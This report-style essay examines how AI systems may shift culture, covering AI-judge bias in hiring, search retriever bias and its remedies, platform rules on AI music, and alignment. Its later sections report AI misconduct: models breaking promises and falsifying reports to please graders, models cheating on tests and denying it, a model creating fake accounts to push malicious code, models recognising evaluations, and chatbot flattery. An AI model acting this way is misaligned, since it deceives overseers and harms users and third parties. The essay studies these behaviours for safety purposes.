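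Xu and colleagues call this self-preference, but the only AI-written text in each of these pairs was the judge's own, so the test can't distinguish a preference for its own writing from a preference for AI writing in general. When they paired summaries by two different models, most of the effect disappeared. GPT-4o picked DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own, and after the adjustment for quality, only DeepSeek-V3 clearly favored its own, by 12% to 15.5%. The pattern changed somewhat when the models polished the original summaries instead of writing new ones. Overall, the hiring data fit the shared taste that Żatuchin describes. An applicant probably gains from using any good chatbot, even if the employer uses a different one.

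To estimate the consequences, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. A model chose four of ten résumés, two from each of five applicants. One had a human-written summary, and the other had the judging model's version of it. The AI-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely than the human-written ones to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting and the smallest in fields such as agriculture.

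Real applicants differ in experience as well as in prose, which should weaken the effect. The advantage also depends on how many other applicants use a chatbot. If nine in ten do, they mostly compete with one another and gain little, while the tenth falls behind and has good reason to adopt the same style next time. Xu and colleagues warn of such a lock-in. For culture, it matters more than who gets a particular job, because people may change how they write knowing that a machine will screen their writing first.

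### How a search engine acquires the preference

Search engines often rank results with a neural retriever rather than a chatbot. The retriever converts the question and every passage into embeddings, lists of numbers that researchers also use to measure how similar two texts are. It then ranks the passages by how closely their embeddings match the question's.

Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers for source bias on 14 datasets, which covered subjects from personal finance to COVID-19 research. Each human-written passage had an AI-written counterpart with the same meaning. Their measure, ΔNDSR@5, compares how much of the top five each source occupies, and counts higher places for more. The passage at rank *i* has a weight of 1/log₂(1 + *i*), which gives 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39 for the five places. Then

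ΔNDSR@5 = (weight of human passages − weight of AI passages) / total weight.

The result is +1 if people wrote all five passages, −1 if AI wrote them all, and 0 if the two sources have equal weight.

Suppose AI passages are at ranks 1 and 3, and human ones at ranks 2, 4 and 5. The AI passages have a total weight of 1 + 0.50 = 1.50, and the human ones have 0.63 + 0.43 + 0.39 = 1.45. Subtracting the AI weight from the human weight gives −0.05, and dividing that by the combined weight of 2.95 gives a score of about −0.02. AI has a slight advantage even though human passages hold three of the five places. If the top two passages swapped places, the score would rise to +0.23.

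Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on relevance labels, which mark the passages that answer a given question. They favored AI text on all 14 datasets, although some of the differences could be due to chance. Their averages ranged from −0.10 to −0.12, which means AI passages held about 55% of the weight in the top five. The other eight retrievers had no consistent preference. One scored +0.64 on a set of climate claims, a strong preference for human text.

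Part of the bias came from length, because the AI versions were usually shorter. When Huang and colleagues had a model write longer versions, the bias shrank but mostly persisted. For one retriever, DRAGON, the average bias shrank from −0.10 to about −0.04. The longer versions were usually longer than the human passages, so they may have overcorrected for length.

Training on relevance labels seems to be an important cause. Huang and colleagues took three retrievers that had learned without labels and trained them on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search questions with labeled answers. All three shifted toward AI text. On MS MARCO's own questions, the score for one retriever, Contriever, fell from +0.28 to +0.01. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* reports the same shift using a different measure. It also finds that retrievers trained on AI-written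 passages develop a pronounced preference for AI text. A search company that retrains on today's web could therefore strengthen the bias unintentionally.

There is good evidence that training causes the bias, but only weak evidence about which feature of the prose retrievers learn to favor. Huang and colleagues observe that the labeled answers tend to be smoother and more predictable than the rest of the collection, as AI text is too, so a retriever could learn to treat smoothness as a sign of relevance. But the correlation between a passage's predictability and its score was tiny, between −0.02 and −0.03 (the sign is negative because the measure rises as text becomes less predictable). *Training-Induced Bias* tried to measure predictability from inside the retrievers and found that it matched relevance barely better than chance.

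### Is AI-written text simply better?

A curator should prefer better writing, and sometimes the AI version is better. People chose GPT-4's abstracts 61% of the time, compared with 78% for the models, so people shared about two-fifths of the models' lean away from an even split. One study that Xu and colleagues cite found that algorithmic help with résumés improved the writing and led to more hiring. Research that Żatuchin reviews found that where answers can be checked, as in mathematics, strong models mostly favored their own answers because those answers were right.

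However, quality can't fully explain the models' preferences. People preferred the human-written product descriptions that the models rejected. In the hiring study, 18 annotators also compared summaries, and the models still chose their own when the annotators thought the human-written one was better. Only three annotators judged each pairing of writers, so this check is better evidence that the bias exists than of its size.

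A curator that treats polish as quality is also relying on a signal that has lost much of its value, even if polished text is pleasanter to read. Before chatbots, an employer could learn something about an applicant's effort and skill from a carefully written summary. Now anyone can produce one in seconds, so the employer learns much less from it.

If drift means moving away from what people would choose, a remedy should make a curator pick GPT-4's abstracts about 61% of the time, as people did, not 50%. Huang and colleagues treat zero as the neutral score, which assumes that readers don't care which of two equivalent passages they get, but nobody asked those readers whether they had a preference. If they prefer the smoother version, a company that corrected its search engine to zero could overshoot.

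### What the remedies achieve

| Remedy | Tested on | Bias before | Bias after | Reported effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore a text's origin | Résumés | 72% to 82% | 30% to 61% | None reported |
| Let three models vote | Résumés | 72% to 82% | 23% to 30% | None reported |
| Balance the training examples | Search | −0.097 | −0.023 | Falls from 0.493 to 0.475 |
| Remove one direction from the embeddings | Search | −0.10 to −0.12 | −0.01 to −0.07 | None reported |

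Xu and colleagues told the judging model not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written a résumé, and to "focus only on the quality of the content". The bias of Meta's LLaMA 3.3 toward its own summaries fell from 79% to 30%. GPT-4o's fell only from 82% to 61%, so it still picked its own summary about 80 times in 100. An employer can add such an instruction in a minute, but its effect is limited because nobody had told the model who wrote the summaries. The model was responding to something in the prose, which it may not treat as a sign of who wrote it.

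Pagan and colleagues found a similar limit when models from three companies selected social media posts. Changing the instructions greatly affected how toxic the selected posts were but had much less effect on their political balance. Under most instructions, the models overrepresented left-leaning authors on X, although they saw only the text of the posts. When told simply to rank the posts, with no aim given, the models strongly favored polarized ones, so leaving out an aim didn't make them neutral.

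**Voting.** The second remedy that Xu and colleagues tried adds two very small models to the judge and goes with the majority. It cut the bias by 60% to 71%, but much of that improvement may be noise. If the two small models chose at random, they would outvote the large model one time in four. That alone would halve the bias, from 82% to 41% in GPT-4o's case, and the measured result was 30%. Random votes would also halve the large model's ability to pick the better applicant, so anyone considering this method should first test it on résumés of clearly different merit.

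**Balanced training examples.** A retriever learns by comparing a passage that answers a question with others that don't. Engineers usually find the others by searching the whole collection, where the prose is rougher. Huang and colleagues instead used only passages that answered other questions, so both sides of the comparison were equally polished and polish was less useful as a clue. The average bias fell by about three-quarters, but that overstates the improvement because bias toward human text on some datasets canceled bias toward AI text on others. The average size of the bias, regardless of direction, fell by half, from 0.099 to 0.050.

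This is the only one of the four remedies whose drawback has been measured. Accuracy, scored from 0 to 1 by how well the top five results put relevant passages first, fell by just under 4% on average. It didn't change on MS MARCO, but it dropped from 0.418 to 0.350 on a collection of arguments about controversial subjects. A search company might well refuse to accept even the average loss, because users notice bad results but rarely notice who wrote the good ones.

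**Removing one direction.** The last method does not change the retriever's training. Huang and colleagues took 1,100 pairs of human and AI passages with the same meaning and calculated the average difference between their embeddings. This difference is a direction in the space of embeddings. If embeddings were points on a flat map, AI passages might usually lie east of their human counterparts. The correction would move every passage onto the same north–south line, removing differences in east–west position while keeping each passage's north–south position. If *v* is a passage's embedding and *n* is the direction scaled to length 1, the corrected embedding is *v* − (*v* · *n*)*n*.

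Between 13% and 68% of the average bias remained, depending on the retriever. The lowest figure, for ANCE, is again partly due to opposite biases canceling out, because ANCE now favored human text on several datasets. Counting bias either way, about 39% remained. The method still did better overall than an earlier correction from *Perplexity Trap*, which is based on predictability. It also worked on passages by a different AI model from the one used to find the direction, reducing the bias in 23 of 25 cases. It needs only one small calculation per passage.

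The published tables for this method show how much bias remains, but not how accurate the search still is. Accuracy could fall, because the east–west position may also carry meaning that helps answer questions. This method looks like the most practical of the four remedies for a company with a working search engine, but only if the loss of accuracy is small.

### Rules that depend on knowing what AI made

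Streaming services and social platforms have mostly made rules for AI-made items instead of correcting the curator's bias, and these rules differ widely.

The French music service Deezer scans new tracks with its own detection tool. It labels albums that contain fully AI-generated music and keeps such tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. In November 2025 it said it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 34% of all new tracks. Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, went further in January 2026 and banned music made wholly or substantially by AI.

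Spotify and YouTube have been more permissive. In September 2025 Spotify said it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year and announced a filter to keep spam out of its recommendations. It also announced credits in which musicians can disclose how they used AI, and said it would not demote tracks because of these disclosures. YouTube has required labels on realistic synthetic video since 2024, and says in its guidance that the label doesn't limit a video's audience. Its 2025 rule against paying for mass-produced, repetitive videos applies whether or not AI made them. Since late 2025, Pinterest and TikTok have let users ask for less AI-made content.

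The label mainly informs the audience on Spotify and YouTube, but it also affects ranking on Deezer and for Pinterest and TikTok users who request this. A practical reason for the difference is that if disclosing AI use led to fewer listeners, honest musicians would lose out to those who kept quiet, and soon few would disclose it. A platform that wants to demote AI-made work therefore needs a way to detect it without the maker's help.

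Detection works relatively well for fully generated music, because the popular generators leave traces in the audio. But Deezer's figures imply that roughly 97,000 tracks a day are not fully AI-generated. If a detector wrongly flagged even 1% of those, nearly 1,000 tracks a day would be excluded from recommendations, and their makers might never find out why.

AI-made text is much harder to detect. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023, after reporting that it caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Newer detectors are better, but no detector can settle how to classify an essay that a person drafted and a chatbot polished. A rule needs a cutoff for how much AI involvement is allowed, and most writing now falls somewhere between entirely human and entirely AI-written.

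Labels can also bias a curator. Żatuchin cites an experiment by Chae and colleagues in which merely labeling a text as the judge's own work changed its score. If a platform uses a language model to rank posts, hiding the label from the model would be safer. Engineers could then account for the label in a separate adjustment, and set and publish its size.

Correcting the embeddings avoids most of these problems. It needs known examples of human and AI text only once, to find the direction, and then treats every passage alike, so nobody has to decide who wrote a particular page and no writer is falsely accused. But it doesn't limit the volume of AI text. If AI wrote 90% of the eligible passages, a perfectly neutral search engine would still give them about 90% of the places. Exclusion can limit volume if detection works, which makes it the more natural remedy for music, while correction is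 more natural for text.

### The missing test on a live platform

None of the experiments on AI–AI bias, résumés or search involved a real shop, employer or search engine choosing between human-made and AI-made items in ordinary use. Monaco and colleagues audited live AI search engines, but they measured brand popularity, not whether a human or an AI wrote the pages.

A platform would have to publish three numbers to show that its curator favors AI-made content: AI's share of eligible items, its share of items shown, and its share of what people pick when they see both kinds in random order. If AI made 30% of the eligible songs and 45% of the recommended ones, the recommender might be biased, or the AI songs might be better. If listeners picked AI songs 30% of the time from a random mix, bias would be the more likely explanation.

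Deezer has published something close to two of these numbers, and they show why all three are necessary. AI-made tracks were a large and growing part of its uploads in 2025, but Deezer estimated that they accounted for only about 0.5% of listening, much of it fraudulent. That low share might mean that listeners don't want these tracks, but it might equally mean that the exclusion works or that nobody promotes most of them. The figures can't show what the recommender would have done without the rule.

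A search company could run a cleaner test by removing the AI direction from the embeddings for a random 5% of searches. Engineers would then compare these searches with the rest, measuring how often users clicked on human-written and AI-written pages and how often they rephrased their question. The engineers would need to know the authorship of only a sample of pages, which people could check by hand. They could also use the rate of rephrased questions to measure how much the correction reduces accuracy.

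## Can alignment work stop AI systems from steering culture toward goals of their own?

An AI system with a goal of its own might resist when engineers try to correct it, unlike a search engine that ranks smooth prose too highly without any purpose in doing so. Alignment work is the main remedy for AI systems with such goals, and it can probably reduce the risk. One company has already held back a model that did badly on alignment tests. But nobody has published a case of an AI system trying to change a culture for its own ends, so nobody knows how well any remedy for this driver works.

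### Three explanations for one slanted answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a proposed law that would limit AI, and it gives four arguments against the law and none for it. The company that runs the chatbot may have told it to oppose the law. Or the user may have sounded hostile to the law, and the chatbot may have learned in training that people reward agreement. A third possibility, and the only one that is goal-directed influence, is that the law might interfere with something the system is trying to achieve.

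An AI system could give the same answer about a law because a company instructed it to, because its developer rewarded agreement, or because it had its own reason to oppose the law, but the remedies differ. A disclosure rule could expose the company's instruction, and the developer could stop rewarding agreement, but neither would do much about a system with its own reason to oppose the law.

A goal differs from a slant in how the system would react to new information. A model that plays down criticism of AI because its training text did so will keep doing it even when this makes restrictions more likely. A system with the goal of avoiding restrictions would change its message once it concluded that another message worked better.

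| Kind of influence | Whose aim it serves | Evidence as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered persuasion | Whoever gives the instruction | Strong, from large experiments on people |
| Learned flattery | Nobody's in particular | Moderate, from real conversations, with little on lasting effects |
| Goal-directed influence | The system's own | None on culture, but some models pursue high scores against their developers' wishes |

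### Persuasion on request

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted with one of 19 models, and rated the statement again. Each conversation covered one of 707 issues, and the researchers told the model which side to argue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

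Tailoring messages to the individual added only 0.4 points to persuasiveness, though this is the focus of much of the worry about AI persuasion. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points even though they were probably the same size, so the difference seems to come from how OpenAI trained them after pretraining. A developer can therefore change how persuasive a model is, perhaps without meaning to, and can measure the change before release.

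The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. The instruction to use facts also made some models less accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Training a model to be truthful would solve only part of the problem, because a system could still move opinion with true claims that all support the same side.

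The participants were paid volunteers, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through a dense political argument with a chatbot in ordinary life. Opinions on policy may also shift more easily than musical taste or beliefs about marriage. But the technology has improved since. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than human experts in written conversations.

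None of these models chose which side to argue, but the experiments show how much influence a system could have if it had a goal. Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies from a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August version of GPT-4o. The result also shows a limit to what alignment can do, because a political campaign could use the same method with a model that follows instructions perfectly.

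### Flattery that users like

*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations and judged whether each one could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment, or take over the user's personal decisions.

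Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on society and culture, but in fewer than 1% of those on software.

The usual mechanism was flattery. Claude more often agreed emphatically with what the user already believed than invented a falsehood. For example, it answered "CONFIRMED" to someone who claimed to be the target of a conspiracy. Some users then acted on those beliefs. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

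None of this suggests that Claude was pursuing a goal. Flattery also tends to reinforce the views people already hold, so a million flattered users needn't end up with the same beliefs. It may affect culture by making people more certain and more willing to let a chatbot settle personal questions, but the study didn't follow anyone beyond a single conversation. The ratings are also approximate. The AI rater came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

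Users rated these conversations more favorably than usual, so a developer that trains on such ratings rewards the behavior. Anthropic's researchers also tested a model that predicts which answers people prefer. Although its developers had explicitly trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher and didn't reliably discourage the problem.

### A model that sides with its grader

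The best evidence that models can acquire aims their developers didn't intend comes from reinforcement learning. There, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model toward whatever scored well. The model might learn to do the tasks as intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

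Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and were given a programming task that gave them an incentive to break that promise.

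The models were unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

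The late version was already breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. So the documents about a grader that rewarded completion changed little, and the belief that honesty was rewarded made the model behave honestly. This makes it harder to judge a model by its good behavior, which may depend on what the model believes is rewarded.

OpenAI never released these versions, and safety training might have changed the result. But finished models also cheat to score well. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models in a British government test cheated on hacking tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

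A model that seeks a high score is not an obvious threat to culture, since it can usually get one without changing what the public believes. The threat would be greater if the score depended on an audience, for instance if a company trained an assistant to keep people subscribed. Højmark and colleagues also distinguish models that seek approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect some other objective, such as gaining influence later. The second kind is the dangerous one for culture, and their method doesn't separate the two.

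The closest an AI system has come to goal-directed influence outside a laboratory was an accident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. No real harm resulted.

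The model tried to influence a real person in a way nobody had requested. But it was pursuing the exercise it had been given, and its target was one programmer. Changing a culture would take a goal that lasts across millions of separate conversations, and there is no comparable evidence of such a goal.

### What a passed test is worth

Developers normally look for bad goals by testing a model before release, but this works less well if the model can recognize a test. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 about AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

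Passing a test for hidden goals is weak evidence that a model has none if a model with such a goal would usually suspect the test and behave well. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. A model with one fails the test 80% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and a model without one always passes. If the model never suspects a test, a pass lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to about 2%. But if a model with a hidden goal suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does, it fails only about 3% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.7%.

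The real situation is probably better than that, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that awareness of a test appeared to shape one of the model's choices in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report in which direction, or by how much, the model's behavior changed.

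This gap has already caused a disagreement. When researchers investigated the July incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI differ over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model believes nothing is real.

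Cultural influence is also hard to test for because no single answer need be wrong. For example, an assistant might mention a certain criticism of AI companies in 48% of its news summaries, where a neutral one would mention it in 50%. An auditor would need about 10,000 summaries from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Generating them would cost little, but someone would have to decide what a neutral assistant would write, and the result would show only that the assistant has a slant.

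### Training against manipulation

Developers can act on this driver most directly through training. To reduce flattery, a fairly clear first step is to give less weight to the ratings users click in the moment and more to what the same users think later. For example, a company could ask people a week afterward whether they were glad they followed the chatbot's advice, and train on those answers. *Who's in Charge?* identifies reliance on short-term preferences as a likely weakness but doesn't test a replacement.

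Developers can also measure a model's persuasiveness and use the result to guide training. A company could repeat Hackenburg's experiment without telling the model to persuade anyone. If people who had only asked for information about a law became six points more hostile to it, the company could adjust the training and run the experiment again. Some shift would be legitimate, since people should change their minds when they learn something, so the company would have to compare the shift with the one produced by a good human-written briefing on the same subject.

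Hidden goals are harder to train away. The standard approach is to find bad behavior and train against it, but Højmark and colleagues explain that this may only teach a reward-seeking model what the grader rewards in that situation. They cite earlier research in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Adding more varied training tasks, the usual fix when a model learns the wrong thing, may not help either, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will also get full marks on the new tasks.

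### Audits for hidden goals

The method with the two copies is a kind of audit, and it has passed a reasonable check. Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership), and the method identified the right party in most of the tests. It was least successful with the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The method also gave higher scores to models that had learned to cheat. For one of these, beliefs about the grader shifted a choice of programming style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

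Nobody seems to have applied the method to influence on the public, but it could plausibly be adapted. An auditor could train one copy of a model to believe that a proposed law would shut down systems like it, and another to believe that the law exempts them. The training documents for both copies would describe the same effects on people. Both copies would then summarize the same news stories about the law. If they left out the same arguments, the slant would be a habit rather than a response to the threat. If only the threatened copy left out arguments in favor of the law, that would be the first direct evidence of goal-directed influence on a public question.

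Such an audit can find only the goals that someone thinks to look for. It also requires retraining the model, so outsiders could audit open models but would need the developer's cooperation to audit closed ones. Auditors can partly make up for the audit's narrow scope by examining the model's internal calculations. Højmark and colleagues describe work at Anthropic that found signs of attention to the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, where the model had written nothing about the grader.

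Companies also monitor models after release, usually by having one AI system review what another does. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Monitoring is also poorly suited to catching cultural influence. It is meant to stop harmful actions, such as an attack on a computer system, and a news summary that leaves out one argument doesn't look like a harmful action.

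### Release rules

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. The decision is a precedent for a leading company giving up a finished product in a competitive market because of how the model behaved in alignment tests.

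It is a weaker precedent for culture. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authority and reported honestly on what it had done. Neither measured influence on users. A model that scrupulously followed instructions but slanted its summaries could have passed both.

The rules are also voluntary, and companies apply them differently. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted the pause with Anthropic's insistence that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos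 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", and Anthropic released the model anyway. That may have been the right decision, since the estimated risk was still low. But the company was judging its own product, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible undetected test awareness among the limitations of its assessment.

Campaigners could ask AI companies to add a test of unrequested persuasion to their existing release tests. Each company could publish how far each new model moves opinion when nobody has asked it to, and commit to explaining any large increase over the previous model. This is a fairly modest request, because the companies already have staff to run release tests, and OpenAI recently acted on the result of one.

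### Is alignment enough?

People who worry about AI's effect on culture disagree about how much of the problem alignment would solve. Some think alignment has to come first because a misaligned system could undo every other remedy. AI systems already help with several of those remedies by judging which posts are hostile, rating conversations for harmful influence, and writing much of the software involved. If these systems shared a goal of their own, they might undo a fairer feed or a corrected search engine once it conflicted with that goal.

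Others reply, as Kulveit and colleagues do in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that culture can drift even if every system does what it is told. *Who's in Charge?* describes how this could happen while people are still working. Someone who lets an obedient assistant make most of the choices produces work that reflects the assistant's values more than their own. If that work is cheaper or faster, it outcompetes work in which people make more of the choices themselves.

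Those who put alignment first would have to show that AI systems are likely to develop goals that involve the public, since a model that pursues only a high score on a programming task has little reason to influence what people sing or believe. They would also have to show that such a system could defeat the other remedies in practice. Researchers could test this second claim by giving a model a harmless hidden goal, such as promoting one style of painting, and letting it run an experimental feed. Another team that didn't know the goal would then try to correct the feed with ordinary audits and adjustments. If the team usually succeeded, the case for putting alignment first would be weaker.

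People who think alignment isn't enough have some evidence, because models without an apparent goal prefer AI-written product descriptions and pull Indian writers toward American habits. But they lack evidence that such effects last and add up outside an experiment. To get it, they would need to follow a large group of people for years, find that its culture had moved away from what its members would choose, and rule out that the AI systems involved had goals of their own. On present evidence, they have the stronger case about what is happening now, while the argument for alignment rests on how much worse a system with its own goals could be.

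Part of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. If it means that a system does what its user asks, an aligned system could still flatter its user, or persuade people when a user tells it to. If it means that a system serves what people would want after careful thought, flattery is an alignment failure, and solving alignment would solve much more of the problem.

Even the generous definition leaves out effects that build up across users, because it concerns one user at a time. A best man who asks for help with a wedding speech may get a warm, funny one and, on reflection, still want exactly that speech. But if every best man that summer gets a similar speech, guests who attend five weddings will notice, even though no assistant served its user badly.

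## Does progress against one driver last if the others continue?

A remedy for one driver of cultural drift leaves the other three in place, so it probably delays drift more than it stops it. How long the delay lasts depends on how the drivers combine, which nobody has measured, and on whether someone keeps paying for the remedy.

### Do the pressures add or multiply?

A small model with invented numbers shows why the combination of drivers matters. Suppose 10% of the songs, posts and essays in a culture have a style that AI systems favor, and each driver raises that share a little in every round of writing, ranking and imitation. The model tracks the style's log-odds, the natural logarithm of its share divided by the share of everything else. The log-odds are about −2.20 at a 10% share, where the odds are 1 to 9, and reach 0 at 50%, where the odds are even.

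If the four drivers raise the style's log-odds by 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 per round, or 0.10 in total, the style reaches half the culture in 2.20/0.10 = 22 rounds. Completely removing the 0.02 driver lowers the total to 0.08, and the style then takes about 27 rounds, a delay of five.

If the pressures multiply and their product also starts at 0.10, halving any one of them halves the total, so the style needs about 44 rounds.

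| Remedy | Rounds to reach half if pressures add | Rounds if they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 22 |
| Halve the third-largest driver | 24 | 44 |
| Remove the third-largest driver | 27 | Never reaches half |
| Halve the largest driver | 27 | 44 |
| Halve all four | 44 | 352 |

Pressures multiply when one driver works only through another. This can happen when a curator filters what models write. Its preference for smooth prose tilts culture only to the extent that the models' prose is smoother than people's, so if developers halved that difference, the curator would have half as much to favor. Pressures don't multiply in this sense just because one filter follows another. If a model doubles the odds of a style, and a curator with an independent preference for it doubles them again, the odds rise fourfold, but the two effects add on the log scale.

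If the pressures from different drivers add, the size of a driver limits what its remedy can achieve, and removing the smallest one gains only about two rounds. If the pressures multiply, a driver's size hardly matters, and the best target is whichever driver someone can halve most easily.

Even when pressures add together, later remedies delay drift more than earlier ones. Removing the 0.04 pressure first delays the halfway point by about 15 rounds, and then removing the 0.03 pressure delays it by another 37, so a disappointing first result is a poor reason to give up.

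Both versions leave out resistance. If people's taste for human-made work lowered the log-odds by 0.09 per round, the four drivers would only slightly outweigh it. Removing the 0.02 pressure would then turn slow growth into slow decline, so a modest remedy could stop the drift.

The real drivers probably do some of each. Jansson suggests that AI may come to mediate the creation, transmission and selection of culture in one feedback loop, which would give the pressures more chances to multiply. Shared model bias and the taste of AI curators seem the most likely pair to do so, because search systems trained on AI-written passages learn to rank them higher. Goal-directed influence would also grow with the amount of text that AI systems write and select. Commercial pressure seems more independent, because feeds promoted outrageous content before chatbots wrote any of it.

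### One remedy against a rising supply

Deezer's rule against recommending fully AI-generated music comes close to testing whether progress against one driver lasts while another continues, because the streaming service changed its curation while production of AI music continued. According to the Deezer press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), the company kept more than 42 million such tracks out of its recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. Over the past year, daily uploads of AI tracks rose from about 50,000 to nearly 90,000, and AI tracks now make up more than half of new tracks on peak days.

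These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of listening, so the rule may well be working, but that is up from Deezer's estimate of about 0.5% for 2025. The odds that a play is of an AI track have risen at least twofold and perhaps sixfold, while the odds that a new upload is AI-made have roughly doubled, with AI's share of uploads rising from 34% to about half. This is roughly what we would expect if the rule held AI music at a fixed disadvantage while a growing supply increased its share of listening.

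The comparison is crude. The upload figure is for peak days. Deezer also found that up to 85% of plays of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, so the trend may reflect bots more than taste. There is also no similar service without the rule to compare Deezer with.

One company's limit also applies only to its own platform. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that more than 53,000 people joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, and nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their libraries. One track is a low threshold, but in a separate survey, 74% of people who stream music thought they had none.

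### Are limits on AI only stopgaps?

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to weaken. These limits include requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting what AI systems may do alone, and encouraging people to disapprove of AI that is too independent. Following them often means giving up something valuable, and the more people and companies have to give up, the more reason they have to get around the limits. A country that adopts strict limits alone may also lose ground to countries that don't. They conclude that limits will serve "mostly as stopgaps", though perhaps as useful steps toward something more robust.

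The American attempt to force a sale of TikTok is a good test of this claim. Congress acted in 2024 because of national security, not culture, but its law threatened to remove one of the country's most influential feeds. *The TikTok saga* (Sifaoui, 2026) recounts that when TikTok briefly went offline in January 2025, users quickly moved to other apps, including RedNote, which also has a Chinese owner and had received much less scrutiny.

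By early 2026, the dispute had ended with investors from outside China holding about 80% of the new American company and TikTok's parent, ByteDance, keeping nearly 20%. ByteDance also kept the intellectual property behind the recommendation algorithm. Oracle, one of the investors, can audit the algorithm but can't change it alone. The law changed who owned the feed much more than it changed the feed, so it may not have been even a temporary fix.

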